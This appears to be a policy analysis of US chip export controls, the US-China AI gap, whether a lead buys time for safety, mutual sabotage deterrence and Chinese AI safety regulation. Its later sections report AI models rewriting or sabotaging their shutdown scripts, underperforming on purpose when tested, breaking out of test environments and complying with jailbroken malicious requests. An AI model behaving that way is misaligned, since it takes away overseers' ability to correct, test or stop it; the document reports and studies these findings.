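A lead in chips is useful mainly if it becomes a lead in models. Epoch AI, a research group, measures the lead in models with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The index estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch then measures how long after an American model first reached a given level a Chinese model did the same. In results published in January 2026, this gap averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and ranged from four to fourteen months.

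The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, runs its own evaluations, partly using unpublished tests that developers cannot prepare for. In May 2026 it judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which administers the controls, but its estimate is close to Epoch's. Both estimates predate the models of the second half of 2026.

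Seven or eight months is a modest result after nearly four years of a policy that sought the largest possible lead. The figures also do not show the gap widening steadily, as one would expect if the chip shortage were doing more harm each year. Supporters can fairly answer that the controls leaked badly until late 2023, that Chinese companies had stockpiles, and that distillation helps followers catch up with the leader whatever chips they own. Anthropic believes that closing the remaining gaps in the controls could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months.

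Nobody can observe what the gap would have been without controls, and American companies had far more private investment, which would have given them some lead anyway. The best evidence that the controls matter comes from executives at leading Chinese developers, cited by Anthropic, who name the shortage of compute as a chief constraint and blame export controls for it. One called the effect of being able to buy American chips "huge, really huge".

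Benchmarks may also miss part of the effect of the chip controls. A developer needs one large training run to reach a score, but it needs chips continuously to serve customers, run agents and try out new ideas. A country could be eight months behind on benchmarks and much further behind in how much AI it can use.

### Whether the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

Nvidia has objected for years that every chip it does not sell in China creates a customer for Huawei, whose revenue pays for better chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". If Chinese developers build their software around Huawei's processors, the United States could lose both the sales and the leverage it gets from restricting them.

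Chinese companies that once preferred Nvidia now have a strong reason to support a domestic alternative, because the US government has changed the rules on what they may buy roughly once a year. James reports that domestic chips are taking over the Chinese market. The third phase of China's chip fund also came after the controls.

However, Chinese chipmakers can gain market share even if the controls leave China with fewer chips overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China would have used 100 foreign chips and 10 domestic ones without controls, and now uses 10 foreign and 30 domestic. Domestic makers have 75% of the market instead of 9% and produce three times as many chips, but China has 40 chips instead of 110.

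Anthropic replies that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency anyway, since the state chip fund dates from 2014, eight years before the controls. The strongest evidence for this is from 2026, when Washington offered hundreds of thousands of H200s and Beijing turned most of them away to protect its own industry, even though Chinese companies were short of compute. Selling the chips did not make China give up on replacing them. Beijing may well have refused because it had learned from earlier controls not to rely on American supply, but in that case lifting the controls now would not undo their effect.

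The reply depends on the controls on tools. If the United States withheld only chips, it would give Huawei a protected market and let it buy the machines to serve that market. Withholding the machines as well leaves Huawei with customers it cannot supply. According to Anthropic, China's chipmakers are held back by a lack of EUV machines and cannot make high-bandwidth memory at scale, and they would fall further behind if allies stopped selling and repairing DUV machines. The Dutch and Japanese governments decide whether that happens.

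Amodei accepted that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but he expected the critical period for AI to fall between 2026 and 2030, so a ten-year delay would be enough. The delay may be shorter. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. It had not yet produced working chips, but people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so. If they are right, and if AI develops more slowly than Amodei expects, the controls will have delayed China only before the critical period, and led it to build a chip industry sooner than it otherwise might have.

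### Who gains from the controls

Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling chips to China, and Anthropic has a less often mentioned interest in stopping those sales. Anthropic's Chinese competitors offer similar models at much lower prices, and a shortage of chips limits how many customers they can serve. Anthropic also buys a very large amount of compute, so it benefits if chips stay in the American market. Amodei has argued for the controls on security grounds for years and may be sincere, but the argument would be more credible from a company that stood to lose from them. Huawei also benefits from the controls because they keep its main competitor out of China.

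The American government gained a financial interest in chip sales to China when it began to collect 25% of the price of Nvidia H200s licensed for sale there. Its allies received no share of the money. During the same months, the Dutch government was being asked to let ASML give up more of its sales to China for the sake of common security. China had accounted for more than a third of the company's sales in 2024.

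## 2024 to 2026: the claim that a lead over China buys time for safety

From 2024, people who feared AI itself began to want the large lead over China that Jake Sullivan had sought for national security. They argued that the lead would give America time to slow down when AI became dangerous. On this view, chip controls are a safety measure, and so is fast American development, at least until that point.

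The claim appeals to anyone who would otherwise have to choose between beating China and being careful. Whether it is right depends on how many months a lead provides and whether the people who hold it would use that time for safety.

### Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Anthropic

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about superintelligence, in June 2024. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the technology that let an American-led coalition destroy Iraq's army in a hundred hours in 1991. He also expects an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems do the research and progress becomes extremely fast. During it, developers might have to stop for six months to check that they can still control their systems, or give a large share of their compute to safety research.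 He argues that a two-year lead would allow this, but a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety".

He has little hope of a treaty with China before the race is won. If a few months' advantage is decisive, either side could gain it by secretly restarting its programme, and both would know this. So he wants the United States to win first and negotiate afterwards. Once an American victory was clear, Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

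Dario Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In a passage quoted in the critical essay *The Hopium Wars*, he wants the coalition to secure its chip supply, scale up AI quickly and keep key resources from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported the coalition. He compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off giving up the contest.

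*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that Amodei relies on economic leverage as well as military superiority, whereas Aschenbrenner writes of a "decisive" advantage. Amodei would accept even a temporary advantage. In this passage he wants it for the sake of democracy and does not mention slowing down. He gives allies a larger role than Aschenbrenner does, because they control parts of the chip supply and because the offer works only if many countries want to join.

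*2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, published by Anthropic in May 2026, combines the political and safety arguments for a lead over China. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In its good scenario, Chinese models take until 2029 or 2030 to match what American models can do in 2028, and democracies use the time to set rules for AI. In its bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic says such a close contest would discourage safety, because companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without proper testing and governments might avoid making rules "for fear of falling behind". It also expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead.

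Mike Johnson reasoned this way four months later. But the United States was then, by Anthropic's account, already at least several months ahead, and Anthropic proposes a longer lead as the remedy. The paper offers no evidence that legislators who are afraid with a lead of eight months would relax with a lead of eighteen. It is also vague about how anyone would use the lead. In its good scenario the lead is still growing in 2028, so apparently nobody has given up any of it to slow down.

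### How many months a lead buys

As an illustration, suppose that both countries normally progress at the same speed and that the leader is *L* months ahead.

If the leader stops completely, its rival draws level after *L* months. If the leader drops to half speed, the rival needs 2*L* months. In that time, however, the leader makes progress that would have taken it *L* months at full speed, so it has still delayed itself by only *L* months. In general, a leader moving at a fraction *s* of full speed stays ahead for

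*L*/(1 − *s*)

months. A share (1 − *s*) of that time is delay, which always comes to *L*. An eight-month lead therefore buys at most eight extra months, however gently the leader slows, and then the lead is gone. A government that wants to keep three months in reserve has five to spend.

Copying makes a lead go further. If a share *d* of the rival's speed comes from copying the leader, a slower leader reduces the rival's speed to (1 − *d*) + *ds*. The gap now closes by only (1 − *d*)(1 − *s*) months each month, and the total delay before the rival draws level is

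*L*/(1 − *d*)

With *L* = 8 and *d* = 0.5, that is 16 months. The table gives the extra months for several leads. A two-month lead is Aschenbrenner's bad case, eight months is close to recent estimates, and 12 and 24 months are the ends of Anthropic's target range.

| Share of the rival's speed that comes from copying | 2-month lead | 8-month lead | 12-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
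| 0% | 2 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| 25% | 2.7 | 10.7 | 16 | 32 |
| 50% | 4 | 16 | 24 | 48 |
| 75% | 8 | 32 | 48 | 96 |

In his September 2026 essay on pacing, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. Stopping China from copying could stretch an eight-month lead to a year if copying accounts for a third of China's speed, and to two years if it accounts for two-thirds.

The formula assumes that copying slows as soon as the leader does, but a rival that is behind still has older work to copy. If the amount of copying instead depends on the size of the gap, then with the same eight months and the same 50%, a complete stop buys about 11 months rather than 16. If the leader slowed to three-quarters speed, the gap would shrink towards four months and stay there, because a closer rival has less left to copy. The leader could continue at that pace indefinitely.

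It also matters how a country gets its lead. If America speeds up and reaches a dangerous level of AI six months sooner, its lead grows by six months, but spending those months on caution only returns it to its original schedule. Slowing China by six months adds as much to the lead without bringing the danger forward. The lead-for-safety argument therefore supports chip controls much better than it supports racing ahead. A supporter of racing can reply that researchers would learn more about a very capable model's dangers by studying it for six months than by studying a weaker model for the same time. That is probably true, but racing still doesn't increase the total time available for safety work.

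### How much of China's speed comes from copying

Anthropic's paper argues that Chinese developers have stayed close partly by copying American models, but it gives no figure for *d*. It cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" that the country's AI companies depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who said that distillation lets companies avoid investing in their own data pipelines. These admissions are stronger evidence than a complaint from an American competitor, but they do not show how much slower Chinese developers would be without distillation.

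If the gap is eight months now and tighter policy would widen it to Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months over two years, Chinese developers would lose 4 to 16 months of progress in that time. Their speed would fall by roughly a sixth to two-thirds. This estimate includes the effect of restricting smuggled and rented chips as well as distillation, so distillation alone would account for less. It also depends on what Anthropic, which wants the policy, hopes it would achieve.

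In 2024, Aschenbrenner gave reasons to think the share was high. He estimated that better algorithms contribute at least half of AI progress, and he thought Western companies had made all the key breakthroughs of recent years. He said the Chinese model Yi-34B used the design of Meta's Llama 2 with a few lines of code changed. DeepSeek's later results suggest a lower share. If Amodei was right that DeepSeek was the first company to achieve an expected cut in training costs, Chinese developers now make some of the advances themselves. The share could be 0.5, but a government that planned a 16-month slowdown around that figure would be taking a large risk.

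The effect of slowing down also depends on whether the rival copies a model's outputs or steals the model itself. A developer can hinder distillation by keeping its best model private, but that does not prevent theft. Aschenbrenner feared that China would steal a system able to automate AI research and then overtake the United States by taking less care. Such a theft would erase the lead at once, leaving no extra time for safety work.

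The leading country does better to prevent copying than to rely on it. If half of China's pace of AI progress comes from copying and America blocks all of it, China's pace halves. America could then halve its own pace and keep its whole lead for as long as it liked. Good security at AI companies therefore helps a country that wants to slow down at least as much as it helps one that wants to race.

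### Whether leaders spend a lead on caution

A lead over China lets AI developers take more care over safety with less risk of falling behind, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. The best evidence of what they would choose is in the leading companies' written safety policies, which set out in advance what a company will do when safety and competition conflict.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its policy for testing and releasing dangerous models. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced that the company might change its safety requirements if "another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also publicly acknowledge any adjustment to its requirements, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a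 level more protective". Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject safety recommendations, with oversight from a board committee.

There is a reasonable case for such a clause, because one company protects few people by withholding a dangerous ability that is already available to everyone. But the clause also lets the least careful company capable of building a high-risk system weaken the rules at a more careful one. A long lead over China would delay when a Chinese company could do this, but it wouldn't affect what an American competitor could do.

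Anthropic went further in February 2026, when a new version of its safety policy dropped a commitment to pause training. The original policy, from 2023, listed levels of capability and the protections that each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause if it could not put those protections in place before the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the commitment, under which the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

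Anthropic said that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments could be trusted. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

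Anthropic's reasoning is sensible for a company that would otherwise stop alone, but it also shows a gap in the argument that a lead over China gives time for safety. In early 2026 American companies were months ahead of Chinese ones, yet Anthropic, one of the leaders, decided that it could not promise to pause. If its nearest American competitor is one month behind, Anthropic can pause for only about one month before that competitor overtakes it, however far back the Chinese companies are. Only a government, or an agreement among the American companies, can use the full lead over China. Amodei's pacing proposals later tried to arrange this.

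The American government has not shown much interest in using its lead over China to take more time on safety either. In September 2026 Trump gave the size of the lead as a reason to keep going. The record so far counts against the assumption that whoever is ahead will use the lead to be more cautious, although it covers one administration and a few companies over a short time.

In a more encouraging case, from April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and combine them into attacks by itself. Anthropic says the makers of the Firefox browser used the model to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. The lead improved safety here because defenders could repair their systems before a less careful developer had a similar model, and Anthropic did not have to slow its training. Giving defenders early access would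 do much less against a loss of control, because the danger would then come from the leader's own system.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the Manhattan Project to suggest that people accept less risk once a rival is out of the way. The project's scientists feared that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton put the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Compton in 1942, when American physicists still feared that Germany was ahead, although the paper places the episode after Germany's defeat. Katzke and Futerman quote Compton's later account, in which he thought it "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance. If he remembered correctly, he insisted on extreme caution in the middle of a race. Further calculations soon made the danger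 look negligible, so he never had to act on that view.

### Objections to the entente

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who leads the Future of Life Institute, wrote *The Hopium Wars* in reply to Amodei. He calls the contest a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either builds AGI before anyone knows how to control it, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. He thinks AGI will probably come before the means to control it, because building such systems has proved easier than aligning them. He also argues that a coalition that scales up quickly would push China to do the same, and that both would cut corners on safety.

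Tegmark proposes that countries develop "tool AI", systems that people can control and use for particular purposes, at full speed and hold back AGI. Governments would set safety standards for AI as they do for drugs and aircraft. A company that wanted to build AGI would first have to show with numbers that it was safe enough. For comparison, he cites the accepted failure rate of jet engines, below 0.0001% per hour. He thinks each country would adopt such standards out of self-interest, without waiting for a treaty, and could then work with others to align them.

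Supporters of the entente can reply that an American standard would not stop a Chinese project from risking loss of control. Tegmark answers that China would gain nothing by taking that risk, because nobody wins a race to build AI that nobody can control. That holds if control is as hard as he believes. If a reckless project had a fair chance of keeping control, the American standard would give it an advantage. One commenter on the essay thought the real disagreement was over whether loss of control or permanent authoritarian rule is the greater danger, which seems right. Tegmark's dividing line has also become harder to apply since 2024, because companies sell general-purpose models as tools and increasingly use them to develop new AI.

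*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects to Amodei dividing countries by whether they are authoritarian. It argues that the term describes how a country treats its own people, and that other countries should ask whether it is aggressive. Anthropic could answer that repression inside China is a harm in itself and that China exports its surveillance technology to other autocrats. But the objection is still a problem for an alliance of democracies, because elections do not guarantee that its strongest member will behave well abroad. A smaller ally might reasonably want some say over how America used "robust military superiority".

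Katzke and Futerman attack the idea that being far ahead is safe. If China can spy on an American superintelligence project, it can keep pace, and the lead disappears. If it cannot, it may attack the project before it is finished. They see three ways in which America might escape this dilemma, and think none of them works:

- China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then America would have no reason to race.
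- America might hide its progress, but a project needing so much power, equipment and staff would be very hard to hide.
- China might believe that it could still win, but only in a close race, where America would have no lead to spend on safety.

Aschenbrenner cannot easily dismiss this argument, because it uses his own assumptions. He himself expects the incentives to strike first to be "tremendous". The argument has much less force if AI gives power only in the weak sense. America has been months ahead for years, and China has not bombed any data centres in response. The argument is also less of a problem for Anthropic, which denies that the contest has a finish line after which one side has won for good, though without a finish line there is also less to gain from a lead.

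Katzke and Futerman also give an example of why a cautious government might still build superintelligence. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and, if it holds back, a 20% chance that China will build one. If it considers these outcomes equally bad and cares only about survival, it will go ahead. A verifiable agreement would change that decision if it reduced the chance of China building one to below 10%. A longer US lead might do the same for a while by making China less likely to succeed soon, though China would welcome only the agreement.

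Rendall and colleagues question the later stages of Aschenbrenner's plan, in which he assumes that China would not start a preventive war and that America could then either frighten Beijing into accepting its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses. They also point out that responsible developers will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may decide for everyone. A two-year lead over China is little help if one American company finishes its safety checks early and goes ahead.

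Rendall and colleagues would rather the two countries worked together on safety research, so that whoever built superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to control it. Aschenbrenner might reply that such research can also make models more useful, so sharing it could shorten the lead over China. Rendall and colleagues accept that restrictions on AI may not last either, because better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence with widely available hardware.

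### Sabotage as a limit on the lead

Hendrycks and colleagues agree that a race for superintelligence would be extremely dangerous, but they do not trust a voluntary moratorium that nobody can verify. They also reject an American Manhattan Project, because China would not wait for it to succeed. They expect governments to restrain each other by threatening sabotage, an arrangement they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

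Under this threat, a state would first spy on a rival's AI project, then use insiders or hackers to quietly spoil the training of its model, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear programme. If that failed, it could attack the cooling or power supply of the rival's data centres and, as a last resort, bomb them. Building data centres deep underground would give some protection, but it would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Each government should therefore expect its rivals to disable any project that seems close to giving it a monopoly on power, and this expectation is meant to hold it back.

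If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", a lead can be too long as well as too short. A two-year lead might provoke an attack before anyone had used the time for safety work, and a two-month lead would leave little time for it. A stable standoff, however, would itself delay superintelligence, perhaps for longer than any lead could. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see this delay as an advantage of mutual deterrence over racing, since deterrence slows both sides down.

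The threat under MAIM would probably be less reliable than the nuclear one. Under nuclear deterrence, a government promises to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas under MAIM it has to strike first, at a project whose progress outsiders can barely judge. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is much harder to count than missiles, and they are unsure whether cyberattacks would stop a determined programme. They find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over research that looks harmless, though they think it might if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way.

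Better defences could make the standoff more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that AI companies may become very hard to hack or infiltrate, partly because AI will improve surveillance. A missile attack would then be the only remaining threat.

America's allies would share that danger. Katzke and Futerman list chip factories as well as data centres among the likely targets of a pre-emptive attack, which makes Taiwan especially vulnerable. A country that helps the United States build a decisive lead could be attacked because of it, without having any say in how the lead is used.

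## Whether China is racing, and how it treats safety

Every plan for using an American lead depends on a guess about China. People who oppose slowing down usually assume that Beijing is racing to superintelligence and that it would take advantage if the United States held back. The second could be true without the first, because a Chinese company that only wants to sell a better chatbot would also keep training models while its American competitors paused.

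### Signs of a race

Some of China's leading developers say openly that they aim to build AGI or something beyond it. Liang Wenfeng has described AGI as DeepSeek's goal since he founded the company in 2023. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, told a company conference that AGI was only a beginning and that the final goal was a superintelligence able to improve itself. American executives say much the same, and few people doubt that their companies are competing to build such systems.

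The Chinese state stays close to these companies. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) report in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that Liang met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping soon after DeepSeek released R1. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that China deliberately uses state policy and money to promote open-weight models, so that other countries will depend on Chinese technology. Its report has an annex on the developer Zhipu and the Chinese army's Cyberspace Force.

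According to Anthropic, China's army is already buying commercial Chinese AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. Chinese military strategists see AI as a way to catch up with American forces and eventually surpass them.

This is good evidence that China wants military power from AI, which is a race in the weak sense, but poor evidence that it is racing to build superintelligence. An army can use today's models to steer drones even if no one plans to build a system that dominates the world. DeepSeek also releases its model weights publicly, so the army's use of them does not show that the company built them for the army.

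### Signs of something slower

Chinese national policy strongly emphasises putting AI to use. TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* summarised the next steps that the state planning agency listed in July 2026, which included better large models and agents, more industrial test sites and more AI companies. The agency compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. In November it promised to deepen the AI+ initiative through 2030, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). Frontier research is clearly part of this programme, though none of the steps refers to superintelligence.

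Beijing has refused most of the Nvidia H200s on offer, which suggests it is not racing to build superintelligence. If it expected superintelligence to be decisive within a few years, it would probably have taken the chips. Putting its own chipmakers first fits planning for the 2030s.

China has no visible crash programme either. Rendall and colleagues do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. China's scarce chips are spread among competing companies, and the national AI fund's stake in DeepSeek is tiny. One small sign to the contrary is a Wall Street Journal report from early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

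A secret Chinese project remains possible, but it would need an enormous number of chips. China is short of chips, and its companies would probably notice if that many were missing.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, goes further and calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which stand to gain from policies that favour competition. That is a reason to check the story carefully, but people with an interest in a claim are sometimes right, and Wu's speech at Alibaba is evidence for the story from China itself.

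### If the United States slowed down

How long an American lead would last depends more on China's speed than on its aims. At a given rate of training, China would close an eight-month gap just as fast whether it wanted world domination or only cheap, capable models for its factories. Chinese developers have shown little sign of slowing their training on their own, and without an agreement they would probably continue. To that extent, people who oppose an American slowdown are right.

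It is less likely that Chinese developers would speed up during an American pause. They are short of compute, and a pause would not give them more chips unless Nvidia sold them the ones American companies no longer wanted. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. If so, a pause would slow Chinese developers too, and officials who cite this dependence cannot easily argue that China would race ahead.

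China's aims would become important once it caught up in AI. A government that mainly wanted economic growth might then accept limits that a government seeking domination would refuse. No Chinese developer has yet held a clear overall lead, so there is no record of how the Chinese government would act if one did.

Beijing has accepted delays before, however. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but Chinese companies, which were already behind, had to wait until the end of August 2023 for approval to open most of their chatbots to the general public. The government was worried about political content rather than catastrophe, but if it had put speed above everything, it would have let them launch sooner.

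### Strict rules for chatbots, guidance for the frontier

The approval system from 2023 is still the core of Chinese AI regulation. A company must pass a security assessment and register its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The agency had registered about 300 services by the end of 2024.

The technical standard behind the system requires a company to write at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The standard's list of risks begins with political ones, such as content that could undermine state power or the socialist system.

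The American federal government has no equivalent to China's requirement that companies register models before public release. But the Chinese rules mainly regulate the content that models produce for the public. They exempt research and internal use, so a company can train a model of any ability and use it in its own laboratory without registering it. Recursive self-improvement would happen in such laboratories, and the first loss of control might happen there too.

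Chinese officials address those dangers in non-binding guidance. The main document is the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) traces official concern about loss of control to the framework's first version, from 2024. Version 2.0, from September 2025, made preventing such loss one of its governance principles and warned that AI might "break loose" from human control.

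TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that rewrote or disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, performed worse on purpose when they noticed they were being tested, and broke out of test environments into real computer systems. It also warns that AI has begun to improve itself and may develop faster than people can foresee or control. Two days before the framework appeared, Amodei gave almost the same reasons for slowing down.

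TC260 makes innovation the first priority and calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency plans, but it doesn't propose a slower pace. It also lists foreign export controls, which are part of the West's safety policy, as a safety risk because they could cut off chips and software.

China has no binding national rules specifically about catastrophic risks from frontier models. The rules that officials enforced more strictly in 2026 cover labelling AI-generated content and using AI in particular industries, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). A new state benchmark for large models deals with problems such as data leaks and false answers (Chen, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, 2026).

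A broader law may follow. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported in early November that China still had no single national AI law, but that the planning agency had promised to speed up work on one. The State Council put a draft AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 and then dropped it, so the promise deserves some caution.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Britain and the United States have government institutes that test frontier models. China's self-described counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), does not test them. It began in February 2025, on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris, as a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Its listed telephone number and address are at Tsinghua.

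Singer and colleagues, drawing on dozens of interviews, conclude that its main job is to represent China abroad. It also advises the government but cannot impose requirements on developers. Some of its members test models, including for whether the models help people make dangerous chemicals, though the quality of that work is sometimes unclear.

Several of its leading figures seem truly worried about catastrophe and have influence in Beijing. Andrew Yao won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, Fu Ying was a deputy foreign minister, and Xue Lan advises the State Council. Singer and colleagues think a speech by Xi may already show the group's influence. They also suspect the government supports the group mostly because China wants a place in international discussions. Both could be true, because an institution that Beijing created for diplomacy still gives worried scientists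 a better chance of being heard.

### Published tests and their results

Chinese companies publish much less about safety than their American competitors. By a count that Anthropic cites, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

The research firm SemiAnalysis later examined 857 model releases by nine Chinese companies from 2021 to mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of the 31 had results at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases.

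The count treats every release alike, so companies that put out many minor models pull the percentage down. It also misses unpublished tests. Chinese companies have to test their public services for the regulator and may keep the results to themselves. Still, outsiders cannot check unpublished tests, and an agreement to slow down would depend on such checks.

American models also did better in direct tests of safeguards. When CAISI used a common jailbreak (a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Anthropic also cites an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about weapons of mass destruction far more often than American frontier models.

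Neither CAISI nor Anthropic is a neutral judge of Chinese models, but a gap between 94% and 8% is too large for a slightly unfair test to explain. However, the result comes from one technique and a model from May 2025, and it concerns misuse by people rather than a model escaping control. Because DeepSeek releases its weights, a skilled user can also remove whatever safeguards the model has. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese developers reply that openness helps defenders, who can inspect and adapt the models.

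Chinese safety practice began to change in late 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Tencent published an 81-page account of its Hy4 model and became the first major Chinese AI company to include outside evaluations of frontier risks. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of one model, and Zhipu released the weights of another in stages after security reviews. Alibaba kept its most powerful version closed.

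DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control. At about the same time, Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without DeepSeek's filters and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The higher figure applies to anyone who downloads the weights, because the filters stay on DeepSeek's servers.

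### DeepSeek's release policy

About a week later, on 3 December, DeepSeek published a risk policy covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the company will test without the filters any model it plans to release openly, and place it in one of three tiers for each risk.

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
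|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the usual safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an internal committee |
| L3 | At the frontier or beyond it | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin, and committee approval |

These thresholds rise as competitors release better models. Suppose, with invented scores, that the best open-weight model gets 60 on a hacking test and the best closed model gets 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 70 is in L2. If another company releases an open-weight model that scores 75, the same DeepSeek model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval. OpenAI's clause about less careful competitors has a similar weakness.

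On paper, an American slowdown would instead make DeepSeek more careful about releasing its weights. If American companies stayed at 80, a DeepSeek model that reached 85 would fall into L3 and face the strictest conditions, whereas it would only be in L2 if they had moved on to 100. But the conditions apply to release, not training, and DeepSeek's own staff sit on the committee that applies them. 刘 doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

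### What American incidents do to the comparison

American laboratories have also had serious failures. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from OpenAI, and Rendall and colleagues cite investigations by OpenAI, the evaluation group METR and Britain's AI Security Institute as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. American models have resisted shutdown too. In 2025 the research group Palisade found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, or in 7 of 100 when researchers had explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Palisade and Concordia used different set-ups, so their percentages cannot be used to compare the two companies.

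More is publicly known about American incidents partly because American companies and their evaluators publish more. A lack of Chinese reports could mean that Chinese models have not broken into anything, or that they have and nobody has reported it. American companies are also ahead, and a more capable agent can do more damage when it escapes human control.

Chinese models are easier to misuse, and their makers are less open about testing. This supports the premise that a Chinese lead would be worse, at least for terrorism and crime. The evidence on loss of control favours American companies much less. They already have to contain stronger systems, while a reckless Chinese project is mainly a future danger.

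Thorbecke suggests that Beijing may be more cautious because the Communist Party is obsessed with control, and autonomous machines could threaten that. This is plausible, though so far the party has used its power mostly to control models' output.

### China's diplomatic offer

In July 2025, three days after Trump published a plan for winning the AI race, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. Li's plan built on an initiative Xi had announced in 2023. It calls for help for developing countries, and for shared infrastructure, open-source cooperation and common standards, with the United Nations as the main channel. It also proposes testing for AI risks and sharing information about threats. Li also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation.

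A year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the organisation's founding agreement in Shanghai. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among the founders. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years.

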